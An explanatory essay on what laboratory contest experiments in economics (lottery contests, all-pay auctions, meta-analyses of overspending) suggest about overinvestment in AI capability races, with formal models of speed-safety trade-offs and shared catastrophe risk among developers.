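# What laboratory contest experiments predict about overinvestment in AI capability races

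## Contests, equilibrium spending and what counts as overinvestment

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every participant pays for its effort, win or lose, and more effort raises the chance of winning a prize. Lawsuits, lobbying campaigns, wars and patent races are examples. Since the late 1980s, economists have also run contests in the laboratory, giving volunteers money to spend on a chance of winning a prize and comparing their spending with what game theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such experiments and found that volunteers in nearly all of them spent more than predicted, sometimes so much more that they lost money on average. AI companies, some backed by governments, are now spending heavily to build more capable systems before their rivals do. If people overspend in such simple contests, should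 we expect AI developers to overspend too?

What laboratory contest experiments predict about overinvestment in AI races depends partly on how much an AI race has in common with a contest, and partly on what counts as overinvestment, which is less obvious than it looks.

### Where an AI race resembles a contest

AI capability races resemble contests in two ways. First, a company's spending on computing time and salaries is sunk, meaning the company cannot recover it if a rival's model turns out better. Second, some of the reward depends on rank, so the company in front earns more than an equally good company would earn in second place. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, used an all-pay contest to model the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human intelligence across all kinds of problems. Economists had applied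 contest models to ordinary research long before. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, formally linked patent races to the contests over political favours that the economist Gordon Tullock had modelled in 1980.

The other similarities between AI races and laboratory contests are assumptions. Naudé and Dimitri first assume that the winner takes everything, then relax this because a losing firm's research may still have commercial value. In their model, such a second prize makes teams invest more. They also allow for the possibility that every team fails, whereas somebody always wins the standard laboratory contest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that arriving first helps a company but doesn't settle who leads, since customers can switch to a later model. *Power Couple?* (2026)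 has no fixed prize. Its two AI developers choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Competition can lower the return on extra capability, an effect that a contest over a fixed sum leaves out.

AI companies' spending is also only partly sunk. Gan points out that serving customers, capability research and safety research all use the same chips. A company that falls behind can presumably use more of its chips for paying customers, while a volunteer who loses a laboratory contest has nothing left to reuse.

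### The lottery contest

Most of the experiments use Tullock's model, the lottery contest, in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. It works like a raffle with tickets at one dollar each. Suppose *n* identical players compete for a prize worth *v*. Write *x* for what one player spends and *Y* for what all the others spend together. The player's expected payoff is the chance of winning times the prize, minus the spending:

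*v* · *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

One more dollar raises the expected winnings by *v* · *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² and costs one dollar. The player should therefore keep spending until the two are equal:

*v* · *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1

In equilibrium identical players spend identical amounts, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. Putting these in gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*v* / *n*²

This is equilibrium spending. When everyone else spends this amount, a participant who cares only about expected money cannot gain by spending more or less. The lottery contest has no other equilibrium.

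Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and spend 25 each. Each wins half the time, so each can expect 50 in winnings and a net gain of 25. If one raises its spending to 35 while the other stays at 25, its chance of winning rises to 58%, but its expected gain drops to about 23. If it cuts back to 15 instead, its expected gain drops to 22.5. It matters for reading the experiments that, with two players, no belief about the rival justifies spending more than 25. A player who expects the rival to spend 40 does best by spending about 23, and one who expects 10 does best at about 22.

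With five players, equilibrium spending falls to 16 each, but the total rises from 50 to 80. Total spending as a share of the prize, which economists call *dissipation*, therefore rises from 50% with two players to 80% with five. The general formula is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches 100% as the number of players grows. Each of the five players can expect to gain only 4. These results assume players who calculate perfectly and care only about money, so high dissipation is not evidence of irrational behaviour.

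### All-pay auctions, tournaments and decisiveness

In an all-pay auction the highest spender wins for certain, and everyone still pays. No fixed amount can be an equilibrium. If one player is sure to spend 25, the other can win with 26, which invites 27, and so on until spending nears the value of the prize and dropping out is better. In equilibrium, players therefore choose their spending at random. With two players and a prize of 100, each player is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 100. Each spends 50 on average, so total spending averages 100, the same as the prize, and neither player can expect to gain anything. But in a single auction, two high draws can add up to far more than 100.

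In a rank-order tournament, each contestant's performance is its effort plus a random element, the best performance wins, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen proposed the model in 1981, and others have since used it to study pay and promotion within firms. When luck plays a larger part, effort does less to improve a contestant's chance of winning, so contestants exert less. Within firms, this effort is usually useful to the employer, which suggests that spending on a contest is not necessarily wasteful.

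Decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in strength or spending raises the chance of winning, links the three forms. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) derives all three from a single framework. With no random element in performance, a player's chance of winning is their share of total spending after each player's spending is raised to a power *r*. If one player spends 30 and the other 20, the bigger spender wins half the time at *r* = 0, where spending has no effect, 60% of the time at *r* = 1, the lottery contest, and 77% at *r* = 3. In the limit as *r* grows, the bigger spender always wins, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction. A tournament combines this last rule with a random element in performance, so the amount of luck determines how decisive effort is.

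Equilibrium spending also depends on decisiveness. With two players, each spends *r* · *v* / 4 as long as *r* is no higher than 2. For a prize of 100, each spends 12.5 at *r* = 0.5, 25 at *r* = 1 and 50 at *r* = 2, where their combined spending equals the prize.

The formula fails when *r* exceeds 2, which misled some early experimenters. In 1989 Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran a two-player contest with *r* = 3 and used the formula to predict dissipation of 150%. Their volunteers dissipated only 84%. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that the prediction was wrong. A player who follows the formula at *r* = 3 expects to lose money and would do better spending nothing. In the true equilibrium both players randomise their spending, and their expected total never exceeds the prize. The correct prediction for the experiment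 was between 97.5% and 100%. The volunteers still dissipated less than that, but the incorrect prediction accounted for most of the original gap.

In Tullock's formula, the odds of winning depend on the ratio of spending, so spending 20 against 10 gives the same odds as spending 200 against 100. Some models of AI races instead use a form that the economist Hirshleifer drew attention to in 1989, in which the odds depend on the difference. Gan uses this form, with months of head start in place of money. In Gan's main scenario, a company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar function for rivalry between countries. In that model, when there is no technological uncertainty, a country with even the smallest lead in capability is certain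 to win.

Nobody has measured how decisive the real race is. Gan set decisiveness to the value that makes the model reproduce an assumed speed of development. This uncertainty makes the laboratory results harder to apply, because overspending varies with the form of the contest. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) reports that overspending appears regularly in lottery contests, but not necessarily in tournaments or two-player all-pay auctions.

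### Three things "overinvestment" can mean

To call an investment excessive is to compare it with some other amount, and at least three candidates are in use.

One benchmark for overinvestment is equilibrium spending, which is 25 each in the two-player lottery contest with a prize of 100. A player who spends more than that lowers their own expected earnings, given what the rival spends.

Another standard is the level of spending that would be best for the contestants jointly. In the lottery contest this is zero, because someone wins the prize however little is spent. If both players spent nothing and tossed a coin for the prize, each could expect 50 instead of 25. By this standard the equilibrium itself is overinvestment, even though neither player has made a mistake. AI executives have described their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from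 January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, indicated that he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed. In Gan's scenario, the same gap is measured in time. Three racing companies take 18 months (an input to the model) to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, whereas a common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a more extreme case, in which firms in a sufficiently crowded market race towards AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

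The outcome that is best for the contestants jointly may not be best for each of them. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón analyzes a two-player lottery contest in which one player values the prize more than the other. If that player values it more than about 2.4 times as much, they do better by competing than by accepting a coin toss for the prize. With values of 300 and 100, for example, the player with the higher value expects a payoff of about 169 from the contest and 150 from the coin toss. A front-runner with that much more at stake would have no reason to want a coin toss instead of the contest.

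The third candidate is what would be best for society, including people outside the contest. This depends heavily on the kind of contest. Corchón notes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights, which produces nothing, but might subsidise a research contest. Research creates spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not pay for it. It can also cause accidents that harm people who had no say in the race. Gan's common rule leaves out both effects because it counts only the companies' own stakes, so Gan distinguishes it from a social optimum.

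In the example with a prize of 100, actual spending, equilibrium spending and the best amount for society can differ widely. Suppose that two companies each spend 35, while the equilibrium is 25. Suppose also that each of the first 45 dollars a company spends on research brings outsiders benefits worth 1.50, and that further research brings them nothing. Society then does best if each company spends 45. If every dollar beyond the first 10 also imposes an expected loss of 1 on outsiders through accidents, each of those dollars costs society 2 and returns at most 1.50, so the best amount drops to 10. The equilibrium is 25 in both cases because the companies neither receive these benefits nor bear these losses.

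| Benchmark | Best spending per company | Verdict on spending 35 each |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium spending | 25 | 10 too much |
| Best for the two companies jointly | 0 | 35 too much |
| Best for society, counting spillovers only | 45 | 10 too little |
| Best for society, counting spillovers and accidents | 10 | 25 too much |

The spillover and accident figures are invented, and other figures would give different results, but the pattern is general enough to confuse arguments about AI. A company that spends 35 instead of the equilibrium 25 is overspending in the experimenters' sense, yet in the third row of the table the extra spending makes society better off. In the last row, even the equilibrium spending of 25 is too much for society.

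Contest experiments measure overinvestment only relative to equilibrium spending. The usual statistic is the overspending rate, which is average spending minus equilibrium spending, divided by equilibrium spending. Spending 35 where the equilibrium is 25 gives a rate of 40%. In the standard design, spending produces nothing and harms no outsider, so the joint optimum and the social optimum are both zero and all spending is waste. An overspending rate therefore does not show whether spending on AI research, which has real spillovers and real dangers, is above or below the level that is best for society.

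Even the first benchmark is hard to calculate outside the laboratory, because no experimenter sets the prize and the odds. Corchón considers prizes that grow with the contestants' efforts, as the market for AI might grow with research. If every dollar spent in the two-player contest adds 20 cents to the prize of 100, equilibrium spending rises from 25 to 31.25 each. An observer who assumed the prize was fixed would calculate an overspending rate of 25%, even though both companies were spending the equilibrium amount.

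## How much people overspend in contest experiments

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory lottery contest in the same 1989 study as their contest with *r* = 3. Most later experiments found more overspending than they did, but the amount varies too much for any single rate to be a reliable guide to other settings.

### A session from the participant's side

In Millner and Pratt's lottery contest, each participant faced one opponent for a prize of $8 and could spend up to $12. The pairs changed from round to round. Equilibrium spending was $2 per participant, a quarter of the prize. Participants spent $2.24 on average, 12% more than predicted, so a typical pair spent 56% of the prize's value instead of the predicted 50%. Baye and colleagues note that the difference from the prediction is only marginally statistically significant.

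Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998) point out in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking* that Millner and Pratt's design also had a flaw, because it let participants decide one after another within a time limit, whereas the theory assumes a single simultaneous choice. Potters and colleagues ran their own experiment in Amsterdam in 1996 and describe what participants go through.

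Twelve or fourteen students took part in each session, seated at partitioned tables. After two practice rounds, they played 30 rounds for money. In each round, the computer gave every student 15 points and a randomly chosen opponent. Students chose how many points to spend on tokens, which cost one point each, and the computer then held a lottery for a prize of 13 points. The screen kept a record of what both players had bought and who had won. Students earned about $15 on average for an hour of play.

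The instructions included a table of expected earnings for every combination of choices. A student who studied it could see that going above 3 never raises expected earnings, whatever the opponent does. The only equilibrium is for both players to spend 3. That was the most common choice, but average spending was 5.05, or 68% above equilibrium. It was still 4.50 in the last ten rounds. Two players who each spend 3 can expect to gain 3.5 points a round. At the students' average spending, the gain was 1.45. In about a fifth of the pairings, the two players together spent more than the prize was worth.

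### The 30-study review

Sheremeta's review lists 39 results from 30 studies of lottery contests between evenly matched players. In 28 of the studies, overspending was statistically significant, with rates from 10% to 256%. The median across the 39 results is 72%, so Millner and Pratt's 12% is unusually low. Median overspending is higher in four-player contests (90% across 13 results) than in two-player contests (about 50% across 18 results).

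The same overspending rate also costs more in a larger group. If *n* players overspend at a rate *s*, dissipation rises from its equilibrium level of (*n* − 1)/*n* to

(1 + *s*) · (*n* − 1) / *n*

Players lose money on average once their total spending exceeds the prize. This happens when *s*, the fraction by which they overspend relative to equilibrium, is greater than 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of players. Two players can overspend by 100% before they start to lose money, but four can overspend by only 33%. In a four-player contest for a prize of 120 that Price and Sheremeta ran in 2012, participants spent 43 each on average, nearly double the equilibrium of 22.5. Their winnings averaged 30 a round, so they lost 13.

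Two of the 30 studies found no significant overspending. In a 2005 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, participants spent 30% less than the equilibrium amount. Shogren and Baik (1991), in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, found spending within about 1% of equilibrium and pointed to their new design, which gave participants an explicit table of expected payoffs. The table cannot be the whole explanation, because Potters and colleagues provided one too and still found overspending of 68%. They suggest another reason, which is that Shogren and Baik observed only ten pairs and had the same pairs play each other repeatedly, making it easier for rivals to hold back together. Sheremeta's explanation for both exceptions is that participants had small budgets. Shogren and Baik's participants could spend at most 24 on a prize of 32, and those of Schmidt and colleagues at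 most 20 on a prize of 72.

### What raises and lowers the rate

Sheremeta ran a regression to find out why overspending rates differ so much between studies. A regression estimates how the rate changes with one feature of an experiment while holding the others constant. The rate rose with the number of players and with the *relative endowment*, which is a participant's budget divided by the value of the prize.

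Two later papers reanalysed the same 39 results. *A Comment on the Endowment Effect* (Chowdhury and Moffatt, 2017) allowed the effect of the relative endowment to level off or reverse. *A meta-comment on cross-cultural differences* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) kept that change and added a measure of how divided each country is by ethnicity, language and religion. The table shows the estimated effects on the overspending rate in percentage points.

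| Feature of the experiment | Sheremeta | Chowdhury and Moffatt | Chowdhury and Marini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more player | +20 | +20 | +21 |
| Relative endowment | +43 for an increase of 1 | Rate rises until 1.46, then falls | Rate rises until about 1.36, then falls |
| One-shot contest, compared with repeated contests against changing opponents | +29, not significant | +34, weakly significant | +45, significant |
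| Variation in rates explained (adjusted) | 45% | 54% | 61% |

Chowdhury and Moffatt estimate that raising the budget from half the value of the prize to its full value adds about 58 points to the overspending rate, and that raising it from 1.46 times the prize to twice the prize lowers the rate by about 24 points. The evidence for the fall is weaker. When they looked only at budgets at least as large as the prize, the downward slope was not statistically significant, and they accept that the data also fit a rate that rises and then levels off. Their measure treats a participant who has 50 to spend the same as one who has 100 but may spend only 50. An AI company's relative endowment would be the money it can raise divided by the value of winning to the company, but no one knows that value.

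The result for one-shot contests could matter for AI if a race to some decisive capability happens only once. But it is based on only seven of the 39 results, all from the United States, and five of those seven come from a single 2003 study by Anderson and Stafford. The overspending rates in those five range from 80% to 256%. The 2005 experiment in which participants spent 30% too little was also one-shot.

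Evidence on the effect of the number of players is also thin for larger groups, since only three of the 39 results come from groups of more than four. Even in small groups, overspending does not always rise steadily as players are added. Anderson and Stafford found overspending rates of 94%, 80% and 139% with two, three and four players. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012), who let participants choose whether to enter, found rates of 72%, 45% and 131% for the same group sizes.

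All three regressions give every result equal weight. Pooled analyses normally give more weight to more precise results, but many of the original papers did not report the figures needed to do this, and some did not even report the number of observations. Of the 30 studies, 19 took place in the United States, seven in Britain, and four in three other Western countries. Chowdhury and Marini's finding that people overspend less in more divided countries is weak evidence about culture because it rests on only five countries, and they caution against reading much into it. Their analysis also does not independently confirm the 2013 review, because it uses the same data.

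### Group size and the share of the prize

The pooled studies differ in many ways besides group size. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, isolated the effect of group size by keeping the prize and budget fixed. They ran nine sessions in Pittsburgh, three each with groups of two, four and nine. Participants first answered questions about expected earnings. In each of ten rounds, they could spend up to 1,200 tokens competing for a prize of 1,000 tokens, and the computer randomly regrouped them after every round. The experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round, at 100 tokens to the dollar.

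| Players | Equilibrium spending each | Actual spending each | Overspending rate | Equilibrium dissipation | Actual dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 32% | 50% | 66% |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 60% | 75% | 120% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 230% | 89% | 293% |

(Sheremeta's review used an earlier version of these results, with rates of 30%, 61% and 230%.)

Equilibrium spending per person falls as groups grow, but average spending per person hardly changed, so total spending rose almost in proportion to the number of players. The 230% overspending rate therefore reflects a lower equilibrium more than any increase in what people spent. Groups of nine still lost money, spending $29.35 on average to win a $10 prize. Given what the others were spending, a member of such a group would have done best by spending nothing.

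If AI developers behaved like these participants, the waste would depend heavily on the number of serious competitors. Two developers would together spend about two-thirds of the prize's value, and four would spend more than all of it. But each person's spending may not stay flat as groups grow. Lim and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments generally spent less in larger groups. Those participants often faced several group sizes, which may have prompted them to take the number of rivals into account.

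### Differences between people and between sessions

Individual spending varied widely around the average. In the Amsterdam lottery contest, where everybody should have spent 3, choices ranged from 1 to 15, the whole budget. Sheremeta reports large differences both between people and between the same person's choices in different rounds. Some of the variation between rounds is related to earlier results, as several experiments found that people tended to spend more after winning a round.

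Spending also varies with people's attitudes and backgrounds. People who dislike risk spend less in lottery contests, as do people who are especially averse to losses. In Price and Sheremeta's experiment, women spent 25% more than men, and participants who described religion as very important in their daily lives spent 26% less than the others. Sheremeta noted that no study had yet examined such demographic differences systematically.

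Spending varied more in larger groups in Lim and colleagues' experiment. With nine players, more people spent little or nothing and more spent very large amounts, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in the average. The average of 326 tokens therefore does not describe the people who had effectively dropped out or those who spent most of their budget.

Overspending can vary widely even between sessions of the same experiment. Potters and colleagues ran five sessions of the lottery contest with the same instructions in the same laboratory, and average overspending ranged from 30% to 113%. In Lim and colleagues' three sessions with groups of nine, it ranged from 154% to 285%. A handful of AI companies is a smaller sample than any of these sessions, so the average rate would be a poor forecast of their spending even if their leaders were just like the participants.

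### Other forms of contest

The figures so far come from lottery contests. Overspending is less regular in tournaments and two-player all-pay auctions, and in tournaments spending also varies less from person to person. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee report that overspending does appear in all-pay auctions with more than two players. Davis and Reilly (1998) found persistent overspending with four players, but Potters and colleagues object that participants' limited cash changed the equilibrium. They also object that an all-pay auction with more than two players has several equilibria, so there is no single benchmark for measuring overspending.

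Potters and colleagues also tested a two-player all-pay auction with the same budget and prize as in their lottery contest. The theory predicted average spending of 6, and participants spent 5.96. It also predicted that the players' combined spending would exceed the prize in 39% of rounds, and this happened in 38%. But the theory predicted that individuals would be equally likely to choose every amount from 0 to 12, and they were not. In other all-pay auctions too, people tend to bid either very little or a lot.

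Much money can be wasted even when the overspending rate is near zero, because experimenters measure overspending relative to equilibrium spending, which is much higher in the all-pay auction than in the lottery contest. Pairs in the all-pay auction spent 92% of the prize, compared with 78% in the lottery contest, where they overspent by 68%. If a small lead in capability decides an AI race, developers could spend nearly everything the prize is worth without overspending in this sense.

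Behaviour does not match prediction this closely in every two-player all-pay auction. Rentschler and Turocy (2015), in *Highly Competitive Contests*, ran auctions in Guatemala in which the value of the prize was uncertain. In one version, the prize was worth either 15 or 30 to each player, and players knew their own value but not their rival's. Those with the low value spent 6.21 on average, compared with an equilibrium of 3.75, and those with the high value spent 19.74, compared with 15. In another version, the prize was worth the same to both players, but neither knew how much. Each received a private hint that was right only 60% of the time. Players whose hint suggested the low value spent 11.81 on average, more than twice the equilibrium of 5.10, and in the second half of the experiment players lost money on average whichever hint they had. The situation of AI developers is arguably closer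 to this second version, because none of them knows what winning would be worth.

Overspending also depends on whether one contestant takes the whole prize. *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) compared the lottery contest with a share contest, in which each player's share of the prize equals their share of total spending. When participants learned only their own earnings, spending in the share contest converged to equilibrium, while total spending in the lottery contest usually exceeded the prize. Telling participants what their rivals had chosen and earned reduced spending in the lottery contest but raised it in the share contest. An AI market in which several companies divide the customers would be more like a share contest, where laboratory results give less reason to expect overspending.

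People learn to waste very little in at least one form of contest. In the open-ended game in *Efficient rent-seeking in experiment* (Vogt, Weimann and Yang, 2002), participants learned to play the efficient outcome across different group sizes and experimental conditions.

### Predicting changes in spending

Theory often predicts the direction of a change in spending better than the level of spending. In a 2011 experiment, Sheremeta compared a two-player contest for a prize of 60 with a four-player contest for a prize of 120. Equilibrium spending per person was 50% higher in the second contest, at 22.5 compared with 15. Participants overspent in both, but their average spending was 52% higher in the second, at 30.0 compared with 19.7. In Amsterdam, total spending was higher in the all-pay auction than in the lottery contest, as the theory predicts. Onculer and Croson (2005), in *Rent-Seeking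 for a Risky Rent*, likewise found that American and Turkish participants spent too much but responded in the predicted direction when the experimenters changed the contest.

There are exceptions. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, participants did not spend less in larger groups. In Rentschler and Turocy's experiment, when the prize was worth the same to both participants, changing the quality of their information often moved behaviour in the opposite direction to the one predicted, though these reversals were generally not statistically significant.

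The prediction that unequal contestants spend less in total than equal ones has held up well in experiments. When one side is clearly stronger, the weaker side has less reason to spend, so the stronger side can spend less too. Sheremeta cites several experiments that found this lower total, and Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee report that the weaker players cut back more. These results support the prediction that AI developers would spend more when closely matched than when separated by a wide gap. They are weaker evidence for any particular rate of overspending.

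## The view that rational competition already explains dangerous AI races

An AI race can be wasteful and dangerous even if nobody in it makes a mistake. Five perfectly rational players in a lottery contest together spend 80% of the prize's value, and several economists have modeled AI races in which competition is dangerous as well as wasteful. They usually assume a *speed-safety trade-off*, meaning that whatever makes an AI project safer also makes it slower or weaker. A developer who gives up some safety is more likely to win, but the extra risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. On this view, overspending of the kind seen in contest experiments could make a race worse, but it isn't needed to explain why developers race.

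### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Once a team has won, the other teams' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI affects the outcome.

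A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company with no hatred for its rivals still has *e* = 1 if it cares only about profit and would earn nothing from a rival's success.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* · *e* to it, so it gains *d* · *s* · *e* / *µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *d*, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

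*s* = *µ* / (*e* · *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase. It rises with *µ*, because when capability varies widely between teams, skimping on precautions seldom changes who wins. As *µ* approaches zero, teams take no precautions at all.

The risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about each other. If capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake it. The table shows the probability of disaster that their formulas give for *µ* = 2.

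| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large enough. Teams with only that information take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

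### Which teams enter

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given, while Naudé and Dimitri ask which teams would enter a race. Teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model don't choose a level of safety, so the model bears on danger through the number of competitors.

If a team spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, the team's chance of winning a prize worth 1 is

*a* · *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

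Here *a* is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and *b* reflects how hard the research is. Each unit of spending costs the team *c*. Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team maximizes its chance of winning, provided it does not lose money on average. It therefore keeps spending until its expected winnings just cover its costs, which happens when the two teams' combined spending reaches *a*/*c* − *b*. They call this total the team's competition coefficient.

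If a stronger team has a coefficient of 0.8 and a weaker one has 0.7, the stronger team spends 0.8. The weaker team would then lose money on any amount it spent, so it stays out. For the same reason, only teams with the highest coefficient enter, however many teams there are. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the race for AGI would never have many competitors, and in 2018 they counted no more than about half a dozen serious ones. They saw this as good news because Armstrong and colleagues had found that having fewer teams was safer in most cases.

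The prediction is fragile, because two teams both enter only if their coefficients are exactly equal or their goals differ. Suppose both teams have *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, but *a* is 0.9 for the stronger team and 0.8 for the weaker. If the stronger team maximises expected profit instead of its chance of winning, it spends only about 0.09. The weaker team, still maximising its chance of winning, now enters and spends 0.61.

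The model therefore fits poorly with the view that money alone explains the race. Even with no rival, the stronger team would spend only 0.2 if it wanted the largest profit. The teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model spend far more because their goal is to win, and profit is only a constraint.

### The least restrained developer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest whose players share the risk of a catastrophe. Each of *n* players chooses a level *x*, which measures how little it restrains its technology. For AI, *x* might stand for how much a system is allowed to do on its own. A higher *x* makes the technology stronger but more dangerous. A catastrophe occurs if the highest *x* chosen by any player reaches a threshold that nobody knows in advance. *F*(*x*) is the probability that this threshold is at or below *x*.

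If there is no catastrophe, the players compete in a contest of Tullock's type with decisiveness *r*, in which *x* takes the place of spending. (Polborn writes α for *r* and π for the value of winning, here *v*.) Winning is worth *v*, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe gives everyone −1. A player with a chance *p* of winning the contest can therefore expect

[1 − *F*(highest *x*)] · *p* · *v* − *F*(highest *x*)

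The value *v* compares winning with catastrophe, and it can differ between players. Polborn's historical example is the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to accept any chance of ending humanity, which corresponds to *v* = 0. He later decided to go ahead unless the chance exceeded about three in a million.

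All players end up at the same level of *x*, even when some fear catastrophe much more than others do. A player below the highest *x* can loosen its restraints up to that level and improve its chance of winning without raising the probability of catastrophe, which depends only on the highest *x*.

A shared level can last only if no player wants to exceed it. Any player that exceeds it improves its chance of winning by the same amount and adds the same risk of catastrophe, but the player with the highest *v* gains most from the improvement. If that player has no reason to exceed the level, neither do the others, but if it does exceed it, they all follow. A race between one reckless player and nine cautious ones is therefore exactly as dangerous as a race between ten reckless ones.

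To see when the keenest player will stop, suppose that everyone is at *x* and this player loosens its restraints by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by *r* · (*n* − 1)/*n*² percentage points, each worth a hundredth of *v*. Against this, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by ε(*x*) percent. A catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus the prize it could otherwise expect, *v*/*n*. Loosening does not pay if the gain is no larger than the loss:

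*r* · *v* · (*n* − 1)/*n*² ≤ ε(*x*) · (1 + *v*/*n*)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives Polborn's condition for *x* to be an equilibrium:

*r* · [(*n* − 1)/*n*²] · [*v* / (1 + *v*/*n*)] ≤ ε(*x*)

- *n* is the number of players.
- *v* is the value of winning to the player who values it most, relative to a catastrophe loss of 1.
- *r* is the decisiveness of the contest.
- ε(*x*) is the *survival elasticity*, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when *x* rises by 1%. If that chance drops from 60% to 58.8% as *x* goes from 100 to 101, the elasticity is about 2.

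The condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because it rules out only small departures. Under it, a race can become very dangerous even among players who fear catastrophe much more than they want to win. Polborn's example sets *v* at 0.1 and lets risk rise in proportion to *x*. A player with this *v* would not accept more than about a 9% risk of catastrophe even for certain victory. With *r* = 3, two such players still accept a risk of 6.7%, although each wins only half the time. With *r* = 30, they accept 42%. Each then expects a payoff of −0.39, when both could have expected about 0.05 by keeping the risk negligible and leaving the winner to chance.

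These figures describe the *best* equilibrium. Abandoning all restraint is always an equilibrium too, because a player who shows restraint alone becomes weaker without making anyone safer. Polborn relies on Hirshleifer's argument that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium available. But if *r* is high enough, no better equilibrium exists, and everyone abandons all restraint no matter how little they value winning.

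### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

In Polborn's model, a single developer would be safer than any group of rivals, but two rivals can be more dangerous than many. With *v* = 0.1 and *r* = 30, the probability of catastrophe falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five and 21% with ten. When a player has nine rivals instead of one, a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest, so players have less to gain from taking risks. They still lose almost as much in a catastrophe, because each player dies however many rivals there are.

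The result depends on *v* being at most 1. At *v* = 1, a player would accept an even chance of winning the prize or triggering the catastrophe, a gamble that Polborn thinks almost everybody would refuse. If *v* is higher, two may not be the most dangerous number of players. At *v* = 4, for example, the condition implies that three players are more dangerous than two.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, reached the opposite conclusion a year later. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

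In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists on the team, explained that firms in a crowded market race even when AGI has negative expected value for them because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a rival is going to build AGI with a 40% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every firm 100. A firm that stays out can expect to lose 40. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 45%, but without a catastrophe the firm has an even chance of winning a prize of 30. It now expects to lose about 37, so it joins, even though neither firm would lose anything if neither built AGI.

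In this model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few enough firms for AGI to have positive expected value for them, extra resources lower the risk, because firms spend more on safety as well as speed. When there are more firms than that, extra resources raise the risk. A plausible reason is that firms that expect to gain from AGI also want to survive to benefit from it.

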